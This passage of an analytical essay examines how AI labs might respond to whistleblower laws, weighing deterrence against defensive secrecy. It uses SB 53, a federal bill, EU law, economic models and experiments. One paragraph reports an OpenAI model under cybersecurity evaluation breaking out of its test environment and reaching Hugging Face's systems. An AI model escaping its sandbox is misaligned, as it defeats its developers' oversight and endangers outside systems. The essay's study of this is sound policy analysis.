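# Deterrence or defensive secrecy: how AI labs respond to the prospect of whistleblowing

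## Whistleblower exposure and the two ways a lab can respond

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation, usually an employee, who reports its wrongdoing or dangerous conduct to a person or body able to act on it. Many countries have laws that protect whistleblowers, mainly by forbidding employers to dismiss or otherwise punish them for reporting. A report protected in this way is called a protected disclosure, and the forbidden punishment is called retaliation. Since 2024, legislators in the United States and the European Union have extended or tried to extend this protection to the staff of AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

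Their interest owes much to a dispute at OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them either, because those laws cover reports of lawbreaking and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

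Much of the debate about whistleblowing has concerned how to get more people to speak, but the prospect of being reported may change how labs behave. Managers who know that their staff can safely report them may take fewer risks. They may also share information with fewer staff, so that fewer have anything to report.

### Before and after a disclosure

The effects of an employee's disclosure are fairly easy to trace. An authority learns something it did not know, and may investigate, seek a penalty or warn the public. The lab may withdraw a model. Advocates of whistleblower laws usually have these effects in mind. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls such laws "essentially an information-gathering authority", a way to bring officials more facts using few resources. California's legislature took a similar view in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The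 statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, list whistleblower protection among the means of increasing transparency.

The prospect of a disclosure affects decisions earlier than an actual disclosure does, and it affects many more of them. A manager choosing whether to release a model does not know if anyone will report the choice, and has to guess. Exposure is the chance, as the company sees it, that an insider will disclose its conduct to an authority, an outside body or the public. So a statute that managers expect nobody to use adds nothing to exposure, and a lab can feel exposed even where the law gives its staff little protection, as was the case at OpenAI in 2024.

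Greater exposure to whistleblowing need not improve a lab's conduct, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten people at a lab know of a worrying test result, and each independently has a 2% chance of disclosing it. The lab's exposure, meaning the chance that at least one of them discloses it, is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If a new law raises each person's chance to 5%, exposure rises to about 40%. To lower it, managers can fix the problem that the test found, so that little remains to disclose, or they can tell only four people next time, which reduces exposure to about 19%. Real employees talk to one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the law would still raise exposure and telling fewer people would still lower it.

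The number of disclosures is therefore poor evidence of how a lab has responded. A year without reports is equally consistent with a lab that has behaved well and one where hardly anyone knew enough to report.

### Deterrence, defensive secrecy and their signs

Deterrence means that a company refrains from misconduct because it expects an insider to disclose it and somebody to punish it. Many unsafe decisions in AI break no law, so the punishment managers fear may be bad publicity, the loss of researchers or customers, or new regulation rather than a court judgment.

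Defensive secrecy means limiting who knows, what staff record or what they study, to reduce exposure. When fewer people have access to information, fewer can report it. If managers make a decision orally and nobody writes a risk assessment, an employee who later reports the decision has only their own memory to set against the company's account. Copying a lawyer into a research discussion may bring it under legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications made to obtain legal advice from a lawyer out of court proceedings. The underlying facts are not privileged, but an investigator then has to establish them some other way. If a lab never runs a test, there is no result to leak. Under compartmentalisation, each employee sees only what their own project needs, so two people can each know half of an alarming fact without either recognising the problem.

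Each sign of these responses has at least one rival explanation:

| What an observer might see | Response it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer unsafe decisions come to light | Deterrence | The decisions continue, but fewer people know of them |
| Managers act on more internal reports | Deterrence | More has gone wrong, so there is more to act on |
| Staff raise concerns earlier in a project | Deterrence | The company has shortened its schedule |
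| Access lists shrink | Defensive secrecy | The lab fears theft of its models |
| Staff write fewer risk assessments | Defensive secrecy | The lab has merged or automated its paperwork |
| Staff copy lawyers into research messages | Defensive secrecy | New statutes have raised real legal questions |
| Managers decide orally | Defensive secrecy | A small team is working fast |

The top row is the hardest for researchers to interpret, because we would expect known misconduct to fall whether labs are deterred or are concealing it successfully. Evidence that doesn't depend on insiders helps distinguish the two, such as accidents that third parties notice or tests that outsiders run on a released model, because a lab cannot hide this evidence by telling fewer of its own people.

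A lab can also combine the two responses. It might give its safety team a better route to the board while denying everyone else access to the test results, and an observer would then find signs of both responses in the same month.

### Access limits and the fear of theft

Shrinking access lists should be interpreted with particular caution, because labs have a strong reason to limit access that is unrelated to whistleblowers. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, so anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Limiting access to prevent theft or espionage is security secrecy, but from outside it can look exactly like defensive secrecy.

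The law also pushes labs towards secrecy. SB 53 obliges the largest developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", so employees count among the threats. Trade-secret law has a similar effect. As LawAI explains, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and a lab that lets everyone see everything risks losing that status. A further bill, S. 5601, which two senators introduced on 29 September 2026, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on personnel vetting, insider threats and access controls, and recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill is still a proposal, but it would give a lab bidding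 for defence work a respectable reason to offer for restricting employees' access.

A lab's motive for restricting information therefore needs separate evidence. One clue is what the lab restricted. Fear of theft explains limits on weights and training code well. It explains limits on safety findings less well, but still plausibly, because LawAI points out that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign states reproduce it. Timing is another clue, since a restriction that follows an attempted theft suggests a different motive from one that follows an embarrassing press story. It also matters who lost access and whether they had raised objections. The best evidence would be a document from the time giving the reason, but a lab practising defensive secrecy would avoid creating one.

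Security is a weaker excuse for the other signs. A lab worried about spies can keep a sensitive risk assessment in restricted storage, so it has no obvious need to leave the assessment unwritten.

### What California's SB 53 provides

Before SB 53, the main protection for AI employees in California was Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. In an example from LawAI, safety testers find that a model, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release broke a law or regulation, the section would not protect a tester who told the government.

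SB 53 fills part of the gap. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

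SB 53's new protection covers few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The draft that LawAI examined would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, but the enacted text does not mention them. An engineer outside the safety teams who happens to find a bad result must rely on Section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves. A lab therefore has some influence over how many people have the new protection, through how it assigns responsibility for risk.

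Two kinds of information qualify. One is information that gives the employee reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities put public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The statute sets that last term high. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also take one of these forms:

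- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Expert guidance on conventional explosives, another of LawAI's examples, falls outside the list no matter how many people it might kill. The list also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form. An employee who sees only one compartment of a project may also struggle to show reasonable cause for believing in a danger on this scale. If courts read the wording that way, compartmentalisation would weaken employees' legal protection as well as limiting what they know.

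The other kind is information that the developer has violated SB 53's own transparency rules, which may be the more useful ground for a report. Large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A developer that breaks its own published safety policy therefore breaks the law, and an employee can report this without estimating casualties. But the lab writes the framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

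A covered employee may report either kind of information to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, the general public, or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports from developers and the public. The statute also exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. It therefore exposes labs mostly to officials, at least at first, although the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year from 2027.

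Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information shows such a danger or violation. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This matters for deterrence because a director who has received a warning cannot easily claim ignorance later.

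If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes it easier to establish retaliation, which Sayidali and colleagues observe almost nobody can prove from outside, citing OpenAI's contested dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026.

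### The federal bill and European law

The main federal proposal, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is considerably broader. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a casualty threshold. They could report to their managers, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if it reached no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

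Sayidali and colleagues apply existing law to a recent event in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned an official, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. Under SB 53's danger provision, the employee would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident that the leading labs have recently disclosed has come near that. The federal standard would fit the case much better.

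The bill also protects anyone who reports a security lapse that could let outsiders acquire advanced AI technology. It would therefore give labs a reason to narrow access, since an employee could report them for giving too many people access.

The federal AI whistleblower bill is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. By then, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's text at the start of December. If neither route succeeds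 before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes AI whistleblower protection in the agenda of Scott Wiener, a newly elected congressman who wrote several of California's AI laws.

Congress could also take protection away, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own whistleblower protections but would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. It is unclear whether the suspension would cover SB 53's employment provisions.

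In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the Act. On the Act's original timetable, this takes effect on 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They may report to an authority without first reporting internally, and in some circumstances may go public. Private employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. As in Section 1102.5, the protection depends on a breach. But the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a failure to deal with a serious danger may itself be a breach. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, and remedies vary by country.

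### Rewards, contracts and records

None of these measures pays for information. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees, and the federal bill would award double an employee's lost wages, but both compensate for retaliation. The EU directive does not require rewards either. A reward programme gives a whistleblower a share of the money recovered or the penalty imposed, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of securities fraud. Legal 500 notes that AI staff may have one such option in the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the proceeds. The Act might cover a lab that misled a government customer about its model, but it would not cover a lab just for releasing a dangerous model to the public.

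SB 53, the federal bill and the EU directive all restrict confidentiality agreements. SB 53 forbids a developer to make or enforce any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The draft that LawAI criticised mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, so it probably would not have covered individual agreements. The federal bill would prevent contracts from waiving an employee's rights or forcing the employee into arbitration first. The EU directive has a similar rule against waivers. These provisions matter even where a court would refuse to enforce the agreement anyway, because, as LawAI argues, an employee who cannot predict the court's decision may well stay silent. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* makes the same complaint about AI companies' severance terms. SB 53 still lets labs forbid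 their staff to talk to the press.

Gagging contracts and the threat of dismissal used to be the simplest ways for a company to lower its exposure. Where the law rules these out, a lab that still wants less exposure has to behave better (deterrence) or control information more tightly (defensive secrecy). Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill forbids a lab from sharing information with fewer people.

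Record-keeping duties are the part of the law that could limit defensive secrecy, and the measures differ most on them. The federal bill contains none. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document training, testing and evaluation results, and the directive requires employers to keep a record of each whistleblower's report. SB 53 falls in between. Large developers must put their safety frameworks in writing, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use. If they redact part of a published document, they must keep the redacted text for five years, but that duty does not cover raw test results, draft assessments or a researcher's message objecting to a release.

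## Economic models of deterrence and concealment

Economists have studied the choice between better behaviour and tighter secrecy in firms that fix prices, pollute or defraud investors. In most of their models, a firm weighs what it gains from misconduct against what it expects to lose. This leaves out a good deal, but it is enough to work out when stronger whistleblower protection should improve a firm's conduct and when it should mainly lead the firm to tell fewer people about its misconduct.

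### The deterrence condition

In the simplest model, misconduct pays only if

gain > p × loss

where p is the firm's exposure and the loss is everything that a disclosure would cost it, from fines to departing customers. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, traces the idea to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and its modern form to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker.

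Suppose a lab would gain 40 units by skipping some safety tests and lose 100 if this were disclosed. It refrains if the probability of disclosure, p, exceeds 40%. A law that raises p from 30% to 50% therefore deters the lab, but one that raises p from 5% to 30% does not, even though it multiplies the expected loss by six.

Becker concluded from this condition that the efficient policy is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. If a firm is indifferent to risk, a 4% chance of losing 1,000 deters it as well as a 40% chance of losing 100. Fines cost the state almost nothing to impose, whereas investigators are expensive. According to Sanchirico, later economists have qualified Becker's conclusion so often that it now serves more as a theoretical baseline than as practical advice.

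Sanchirico notes that if people sometimes report innocent firms, p has to become the difference between a guilty firm's chance of punishment and an innocent firm's. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of punishment if it skips its tests and a 25% chance if it runs them. Running them then lowers the chance by only 35 percentage points, which is worth 35 to the lab, so a lab that gains 40 by skipping them is still better off doing so.

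### Paying to avoid detection

In Becker's model, offenders make no effort to avoid detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let them spend money on lowering their chance of being caught, as a driver does by buying a radar detector. He found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Sanchirico illustrates why with a $100,000 fine. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender, and $2,000 if the fine doubles. A larger fine discourages some people from offending but gives those who still offend more reason to hide it.

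Sanchirico thinks the resulting waste is substantial, though he admits that systematic evidence is scarce. He compares the roughly 4,000 staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission with the 12,500 members of a national association of criminal defence lawyers, but concedes that the comparison is imprecise. The association had told the Supreme Court that deflecting government investigations was part of a lawyer's job.

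Whistleblower protection should have a similar double effect. It makes misconduct riskier, but it also makes each informed employee a bigger risk to the firm, so the firm gains more from each person it keeps uninformed.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. A firm gains 40 from unsafe conduct and loses 100 if anyone reports it. If the firm complies, it gains and loses nothing. If it chooses the unsafe conduct, it can act openly, in which case 100 people know, or it can limit knowledge to 10 people and lose 15 through slower work, duplicated effort and the trouble of policing access. Each informed person reports with probability q, independently of the others.

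When n people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The firm's expected payoffs are therefore:

- open: 40 − 100 × [1 − (1 − q)^100]
- restricted: 40 − 15 − 100 × [1 − (1 − q)^10]

At q = 2%, for instance, the chance that all 100 people stay silent is 0.98^100, or 13.3%. The chance of exposure is therefore 86.7%, and the open payoff is 40 − 86.7 = −46.7. With 10 people, the chance of silence is 81.7%, the chance of exposure is 18.3%, and the payoff is 40 − 15 − 18.3 = 6.7.

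| q | Exposure if 100 know | Open payoff | Exposure if 10 know | Restricted payoff | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 30.5 | 1.0% | 24.0 | Act unsafely, openly |
| 2% | 86.7% | −46.7 | 18.3% | 6.7 | Act unsafely, in secret |
| 5% | 99.4% | −59.4 | 40.1% | −15.1 | Comply |

If each person who knows about the misconduct has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, secrecy would work but isn't worth its cost of 15. At 2%, misconduct is profitable only with secrecy. At 5%, it is unprofitable even if only ten people know.

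As staff become more willing to report, the firm switches from open to secret misconduct at about 0.18% and starts to comply at about 2.8%. If secrecy were impossible, it would comply from about 0.5%. Being able to restrict knowledge therefore lets the firm continue its misconduct until staff are more than five times as willing to report. A weak whistleblower law could easily leave a firm between 0.18% and 2.8%, where the law's only effect is that fewer people know about the misconduct.

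Reports may even become rarer. Suppose a law raises q from 0.1% to 0.5%. The firm switches to secrecy, and the chance of a report falls from 9.5% to 4.9%, even though each informed person is now five times as likely to make one. The firm's conduct is as unsafe as before, but the drop in reports would look like an improvement.

The table also uses the same q for the ten insiders as for everyone else, but a firm has good reason to choose insiders who are less likely to report. In the case where q is 5% for the staff as a whole, suppose the firm finds ten loyal people for whom it is only 1%. Exposure falls to 9.6%, the payoff from secrecy rises to 15.4, and the firm acts unsafely again. The other ninety employees' willingness to report is then irrelevant, because they don't know about the unsafe conduct. To deter this firm, protection would have to raise q above 2.8% among the ten people whom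 the firm trusts most.

### What the law can do about concealment

One response is to punish concealment itself. If disclosure of hidden misconduct cost the firm 150 instead of 100, the restricted payoff at q = 2% would fall from 6.7 to −2.4, and the firm would comply.

Sanchirico doubts that penalties for concealment work well in practice, because they also apply to people they fail to deter. A penalty for shredding documents gives anyone who still shreds them a reason to hide the shredding. The state can punish that too, but this gives people a reason to hide the second act of concealment, and so on without end. He would keep some penalties for concealment but rely more on investigative methods that make each dollar spent on concealment less effective. For example, he suggests encouraging employees to keep their own copies of documents, which they can later trade for leniency, so that the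 firm gains less by destroying the originals. Making concealment harder is not enough by itself, because offenders may respond by putting more effort into it.

In the worked example, the equivalent is a rule about how many people must know. At q = 2%, secrecy is no longer worthwhile once the firm has to inform 15 people instead of 10. Giving safety staff, directors and outside assessors the right to see test results could therefore discourage secrecy more than a heavy fine would, provided those people are as willing to report as anyone else.

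The law cannot prevent some kinds of concealment. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that the state often cannot punish people for failing to create incriminating evidence, and finds that deterring one kind of avoidance need not reduce avoidance overall. A ban on gagging clauses may therefore just lead a firm to make more decisions orally and give fewer people access to information, though both practices have drawbacks for the firm. As Sanchirico says, people write things down because they cannot run a complex enterprise from memory alone. A lab that kept poor records of its tests would struggle to improve its models.

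### When monitoring creates the evidence

A firm can also reduce its exposure by not finding out what its employees are doing. Arlen (1994) applied this idea to corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) restated and extended it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. They consider a firm under strict liability, which makes it liable for every wrong its employees commit, whatever it did to prevent them.

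Monitoring affects a firm's expected liability in two opposing ways. It discourages some employees from misbehaving, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect. It also makes the authorities more likely to learn of any misconduct that still occurs, which they call the liability enhancement effect. A securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls will prevent some fraud, but prosecutors can demand its recordings of the rest.

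In their numerical example, five employees commit wrongs if the firm does not monitor, and the authorities detect each wrong with probability 1/5. With monitoring, only three commit wrongs, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If the fine for each wrong is F, the firm expects to pay:

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring

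The firm is better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would have prevented two wrongs. Raising the fine, F, does not help, because the firm expects to pay 50% more with monitoring than without it, however large the fine is.

Even when monitoring reduces a firm's liability, it may reduce it by too little. In a variant of the example, monitoring cuts the wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detection to 1/3. The firm's expected fines fall from F to 2F/3. If F is three times the harm from each wrong, the usual correction for a one-in-three chance of detection, the firm saves the equivalent of the harm from one wrong, while society is spared the harm from three. The firm will therefore spend less on monitoring than it should.

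Whistleblowing strengthens the liability enhancement effect. Arlen and Kraakman include cash bounties for whistleblowers among the ways that monitoring results can reach the authorities, and legal protection for employees should have a similar effect. The size of the problem depends on what employees would know without monitoring. A salesperson can often see a colleague paying a bribe, so an employer may gain little by declining to investigate. A dangerous capability in an AI model may be invisible until somebody runs a test designed to find it, and an employee could then report the result. Arlen's argument may therefore apply more strongly to AI labs than to many of the firms she had in mind. However, a lab that doesn't test its models may learn about their faults from its customers.

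Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make the firm's liability depend partly on whether it monitors. Suppose the law excuses a firm that has monitored properly, and the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. In the original example, a firm that does not monitor expects to pay twice the cost of monitoring in fines, while a firm that monitors pays only that cost. But a complete excuse would let firms ignore the harm that monitoring does not prevent, so Arlen and Kraakman prefer a composite rule, with high penalties that fall substantially, though not to zero, for firms that monitor, investigate and report.

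Such a rule requires courts to know what adequate monitoring looks like. Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty would produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework is broadly similar, although a lab that doesn't want to look for a particular danger has some freedom to leave that commitment out of its framework.

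### Cartels, rewards and kept documents

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide a market. Antitrust authorities often run leniency programmes, which reduce the fine for a member that reports the others. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, compare reduced fines with positive rewards and argue that rewarding individuals, including employees, can deter collusion more effectively.

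When people can collect a reward for reporting misconduct, the firm has to offer each person who knows about it at least that much to stay silent. Suppose that people in the earlier example report only for money. With a reward of 1 per person, the silence of 100 people would cost the firm 100, which is more than its gain of 40. If only ten people knew, the firm would pay 10 for their silence and 15 to restrict access, leaving a profit of 15. With a reward of 3, the silence of those ten people would cost 30, and the firm would lose 5. A small reward therefore leads the firm to let fewer people know, while a larger one prevents the misconduct. Real firms would find silence even harder to buy than these figures imply, because an employee could take the payment and report anyway.

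Aubert and colleagues also discuss how whistleblowing programmes might harm staff turnover, innovation and cooperation within firms. One can imagine a manager keeping a mediocre employee who knows too much, or separating two teams who would work better together. A law's sponsors are unlikely to count these harms of defensive secrecy.

They also consider why managers in cartels often keep documents that could be used to convict them, and argue that reward programmes give people additional reasons to do so. Sanchirico describes something similar without rewards, in which a middle manager may tell subordinates to shred their files while keeping a few that could be useful in bargaining with prosecutors. Protection and rewards thus give the firm a reason to want fewer records and its employees a reason to keep their own copies. Employees have the advantage only once a document has been written.

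AI labs differ from cartels in two ways. None of the AI whistleblower laws offers a reward, so employees have less reason to collect evidence, although a document would still help them show reasonable cause for a report. Every cartel member also has at least one partner who knows about the agreement and might confess, whereas a lab acting alone can confine its secret to its own staff.

### Threats and unverifiable reports

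The worked example treats q as fixed, but a firm can lower it by threatening its staff. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with three parties: someone who may misbehave, a potential whistleblower who would know about it, and an authority that decides whether to intervene. The authority cannot verify the whistleblower's report, and the wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes.

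In this model, an authority that acts on every report, and only on reports, undermines its own deterrence. Any intervention shows the wrongdoer that the whistleblower reported, so the wrongdoer can keep the whistleblower quiet by threatening to punish them whenever the authority intervenes. An earlier version, *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2013), calls the outcome "silent corruption". The authority receives no reports and cannot tell whether there is no wrongdoing or the whistleblower has been intimidated.

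The authority therefore has to blur the link between reports and interventions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its one informed tester has reported it. If the regulator always inspects after a report and never otherwise, an inspection makes the lab certain. Now suppose the regulator inspects 60% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one. By Bayes' rule, an inspection raises the lab's suspicion only to

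(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 18%.

A lab that punished the tester after every inspection would usually be punishing someone who had said nothing. The drawback is that the regulator does not inspect after 40% of reports and wastes some visits on labs that nobody has reported.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, draw from this the practical rule that a regulator should first get people to complain, then scale up enforcement while holding constant how much information an intervention reveals. In the invented example, the regulator could begin by inspecting 10% of the time after a report and 5% without one. The lab's suspicion after an inspection would again be 18%. Once reports started to arrive, the regulator could raise both rates in proportion. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, set out to test the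 related idea that random audits might encourage whistleblowers by giving them plausible deniability and a better chance of being heard.

Intimidation also makes restricted access more useful to the firm. A leaker is easier to identify among ten people who knew about a decision than among 100, because investigating all ten is practical. Employees will realise this, so q may fall as the group shrinks. In the worked example, if q is 5% in the large group but 2% in the small one, the firm gains 6.7 from secrecy instead of losing 15.1. Laws against retaliation are meant to prevent this intimidation, but they usually help only after an employee has been punished.

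### What restricted access costs in safety

People who know about a project can find faults in it as well as report it. Suppose a system has a hidden fault and each informed person has a 3% chance of spotting it, again independently. With 100 informed people, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%.

The ten might be better than average at finding faults, but each would need a 26% chance of finding one to match the larger group, nearly nine times the original figure. Choosing them for loyalty is unlikely to raise their chances that much, and it may exclude the people most inclined to question a result.

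A firm that would itself suffer from the fault has a reason to avoid so much secrecy. If the fault certainly existed and would cost the firm 10 if undiscovered, the lower chance of discovery would cost the firm 6.9 on average, slightly more than the 6.7 it would gain from secrecy at q = 2%. But the firm counts only its own losses, so when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it would if a model helped someone make a weapon, secrecy could be profitable even though it made everyone less safe. A whistleblower law that produced secrecy without compliance would then be worse for safety than no law, because the firm would take the same risk with fewer people checking it.

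### Compliant firms and mistaken reports

A firm that obeys every rule may also restrict access to information, because a mistaken report can still lead to an investigation, a delayed launch or bad press. SB 53 protects employees who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. A law that protected only correct reports would deter most people from reporting at all.

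Suppose that each informed person has a 0.5% chance of reporting a compliant firm by mistake, and that such a report costs the firm 50. With 100 informed people, the chance of a report is 39% and the expected cost is 19.7. With ten, the chance is 5% and the expected cost is 2.4. Restricting access to ten people costs 15 and saves 17.3, so the firm does it even though it has nothing to hide. Sanchirico expects innocent parties to make smaller efforts of this sort than guilty ones, which seems right, since they have less to fear from an investigation.

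An innocent firm can also explain itself. Many mistaken reports probably come from people who have seen an alarming result but not what the firm did about it. If showing everyone the full facts reduced the chance of a mistaken report from 0.5% to 0.1% per person, the expected cost with 100 informed people would fall to 4.8. Restricting access costs 17.4 in total, 15 for the restriction itself and 2.4 for the reports that still occur, so explaining is better unless it costs more than 12.6. A guilty firm cannot use this method because it wants to hide the full facts.

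### Where the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption in the worked example is that people decide independently whether to report, since colleagues talk. If the 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and each team reports together or not at all with the same 2% probability, the probability of exposure under open misconduct drops from 86.7% to 18.3%. The firm then makes 21.7 by acting openly, and secrecy would add little to that. But talking may also make people braver and raise q. The open letter of 2024, which had thirteen signatories, suggests that some AI researchers prefer to speak out as a group.

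The example also assumes that any report costs the firm the full 100, but a report without documents is easier to deny. If investigators could establish the facts only 40% of the time because nobody had written anything down, open misconduct at q = 2% would earn the firm 5.3 instead of losing it 46.7. Misconduct that everyone knew about could therefore still be profitable if the firm kept poor enough records, so access lists alone give an incomplete picture of defensive secrecy.

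A firm is also not a single person maximising its profits. Arlen and Kraakman assume it is, but point out that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of prevention and do not directly bear the firm's liability. A manager who expects a bonus for an early launch and a new job by the time anything goes wrong may not be deterred by a loss of 100 to the employer. Such a manager may also hide bad results from the board, in which case the firm's own leaders don't know about them either.

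The firm may also misjudge q. Before a law has produced any cases, managers can only guess how many of their staff would use it, and a lab recovering from a leak may overestimate the risk for years. The example also leaves out concerns that employees raise internally. If managers could fix a problem cheaply after such a warning, telling more people would have a benefit that the payoffs don't include.

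Finally, the models assume that the law affects conduct only through penalties. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law can also deter by setting social and ethical norms. If a statute persuades researchers that reporting a dangerous decision is part of their job, q may rise even among the ten people whom the firm chose for their loyalty. Laboratory experiments can test whether legal protection changes people's willingness to report in this way, but it is harder for them to reproduce the firm's selection for loyalty, because the volunteers have only just met.

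## Laboratory experiments on reporting and misconduct

Outside a laboratory, researchers can count only detected misconduct and the reports people made. In a laboratory experiment, they give volunteers roles such as manager and employee, and pay them based on their own and others' choices. The volunteers make these choices on computers, so researchers also see misconduct that nobody reported. Researchers can change one rule, such as whether an employer may dismiss someone who reports, and keep the others the same.

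### Protection and the investigator's response

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested employment protection on 648 participants at the University of Hamburg, nearly all of them students. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round had four steps:

1. The employer chose whether to misbehave. Misconduct earned the employer 50 points and cost the bystander 70, or 50 if the prosecutor uncovered it.
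2. The employee, who always knew what the employer had done, chose whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and chose whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60.
4. The employer chose whether to replace the employee, who would then lose a wage of 40.

Half the employees had low productivity, so employers wanted to replace them whatever they reported. In the main comparison, 120 participants played without protection and another 120 played under a rule that barred employers from dismissing anyone who had reported, even falsely.

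| Outcome | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low-productivity employees report real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| High-productivity employees report real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Low-productivity employees report an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| High-productivity employees report an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
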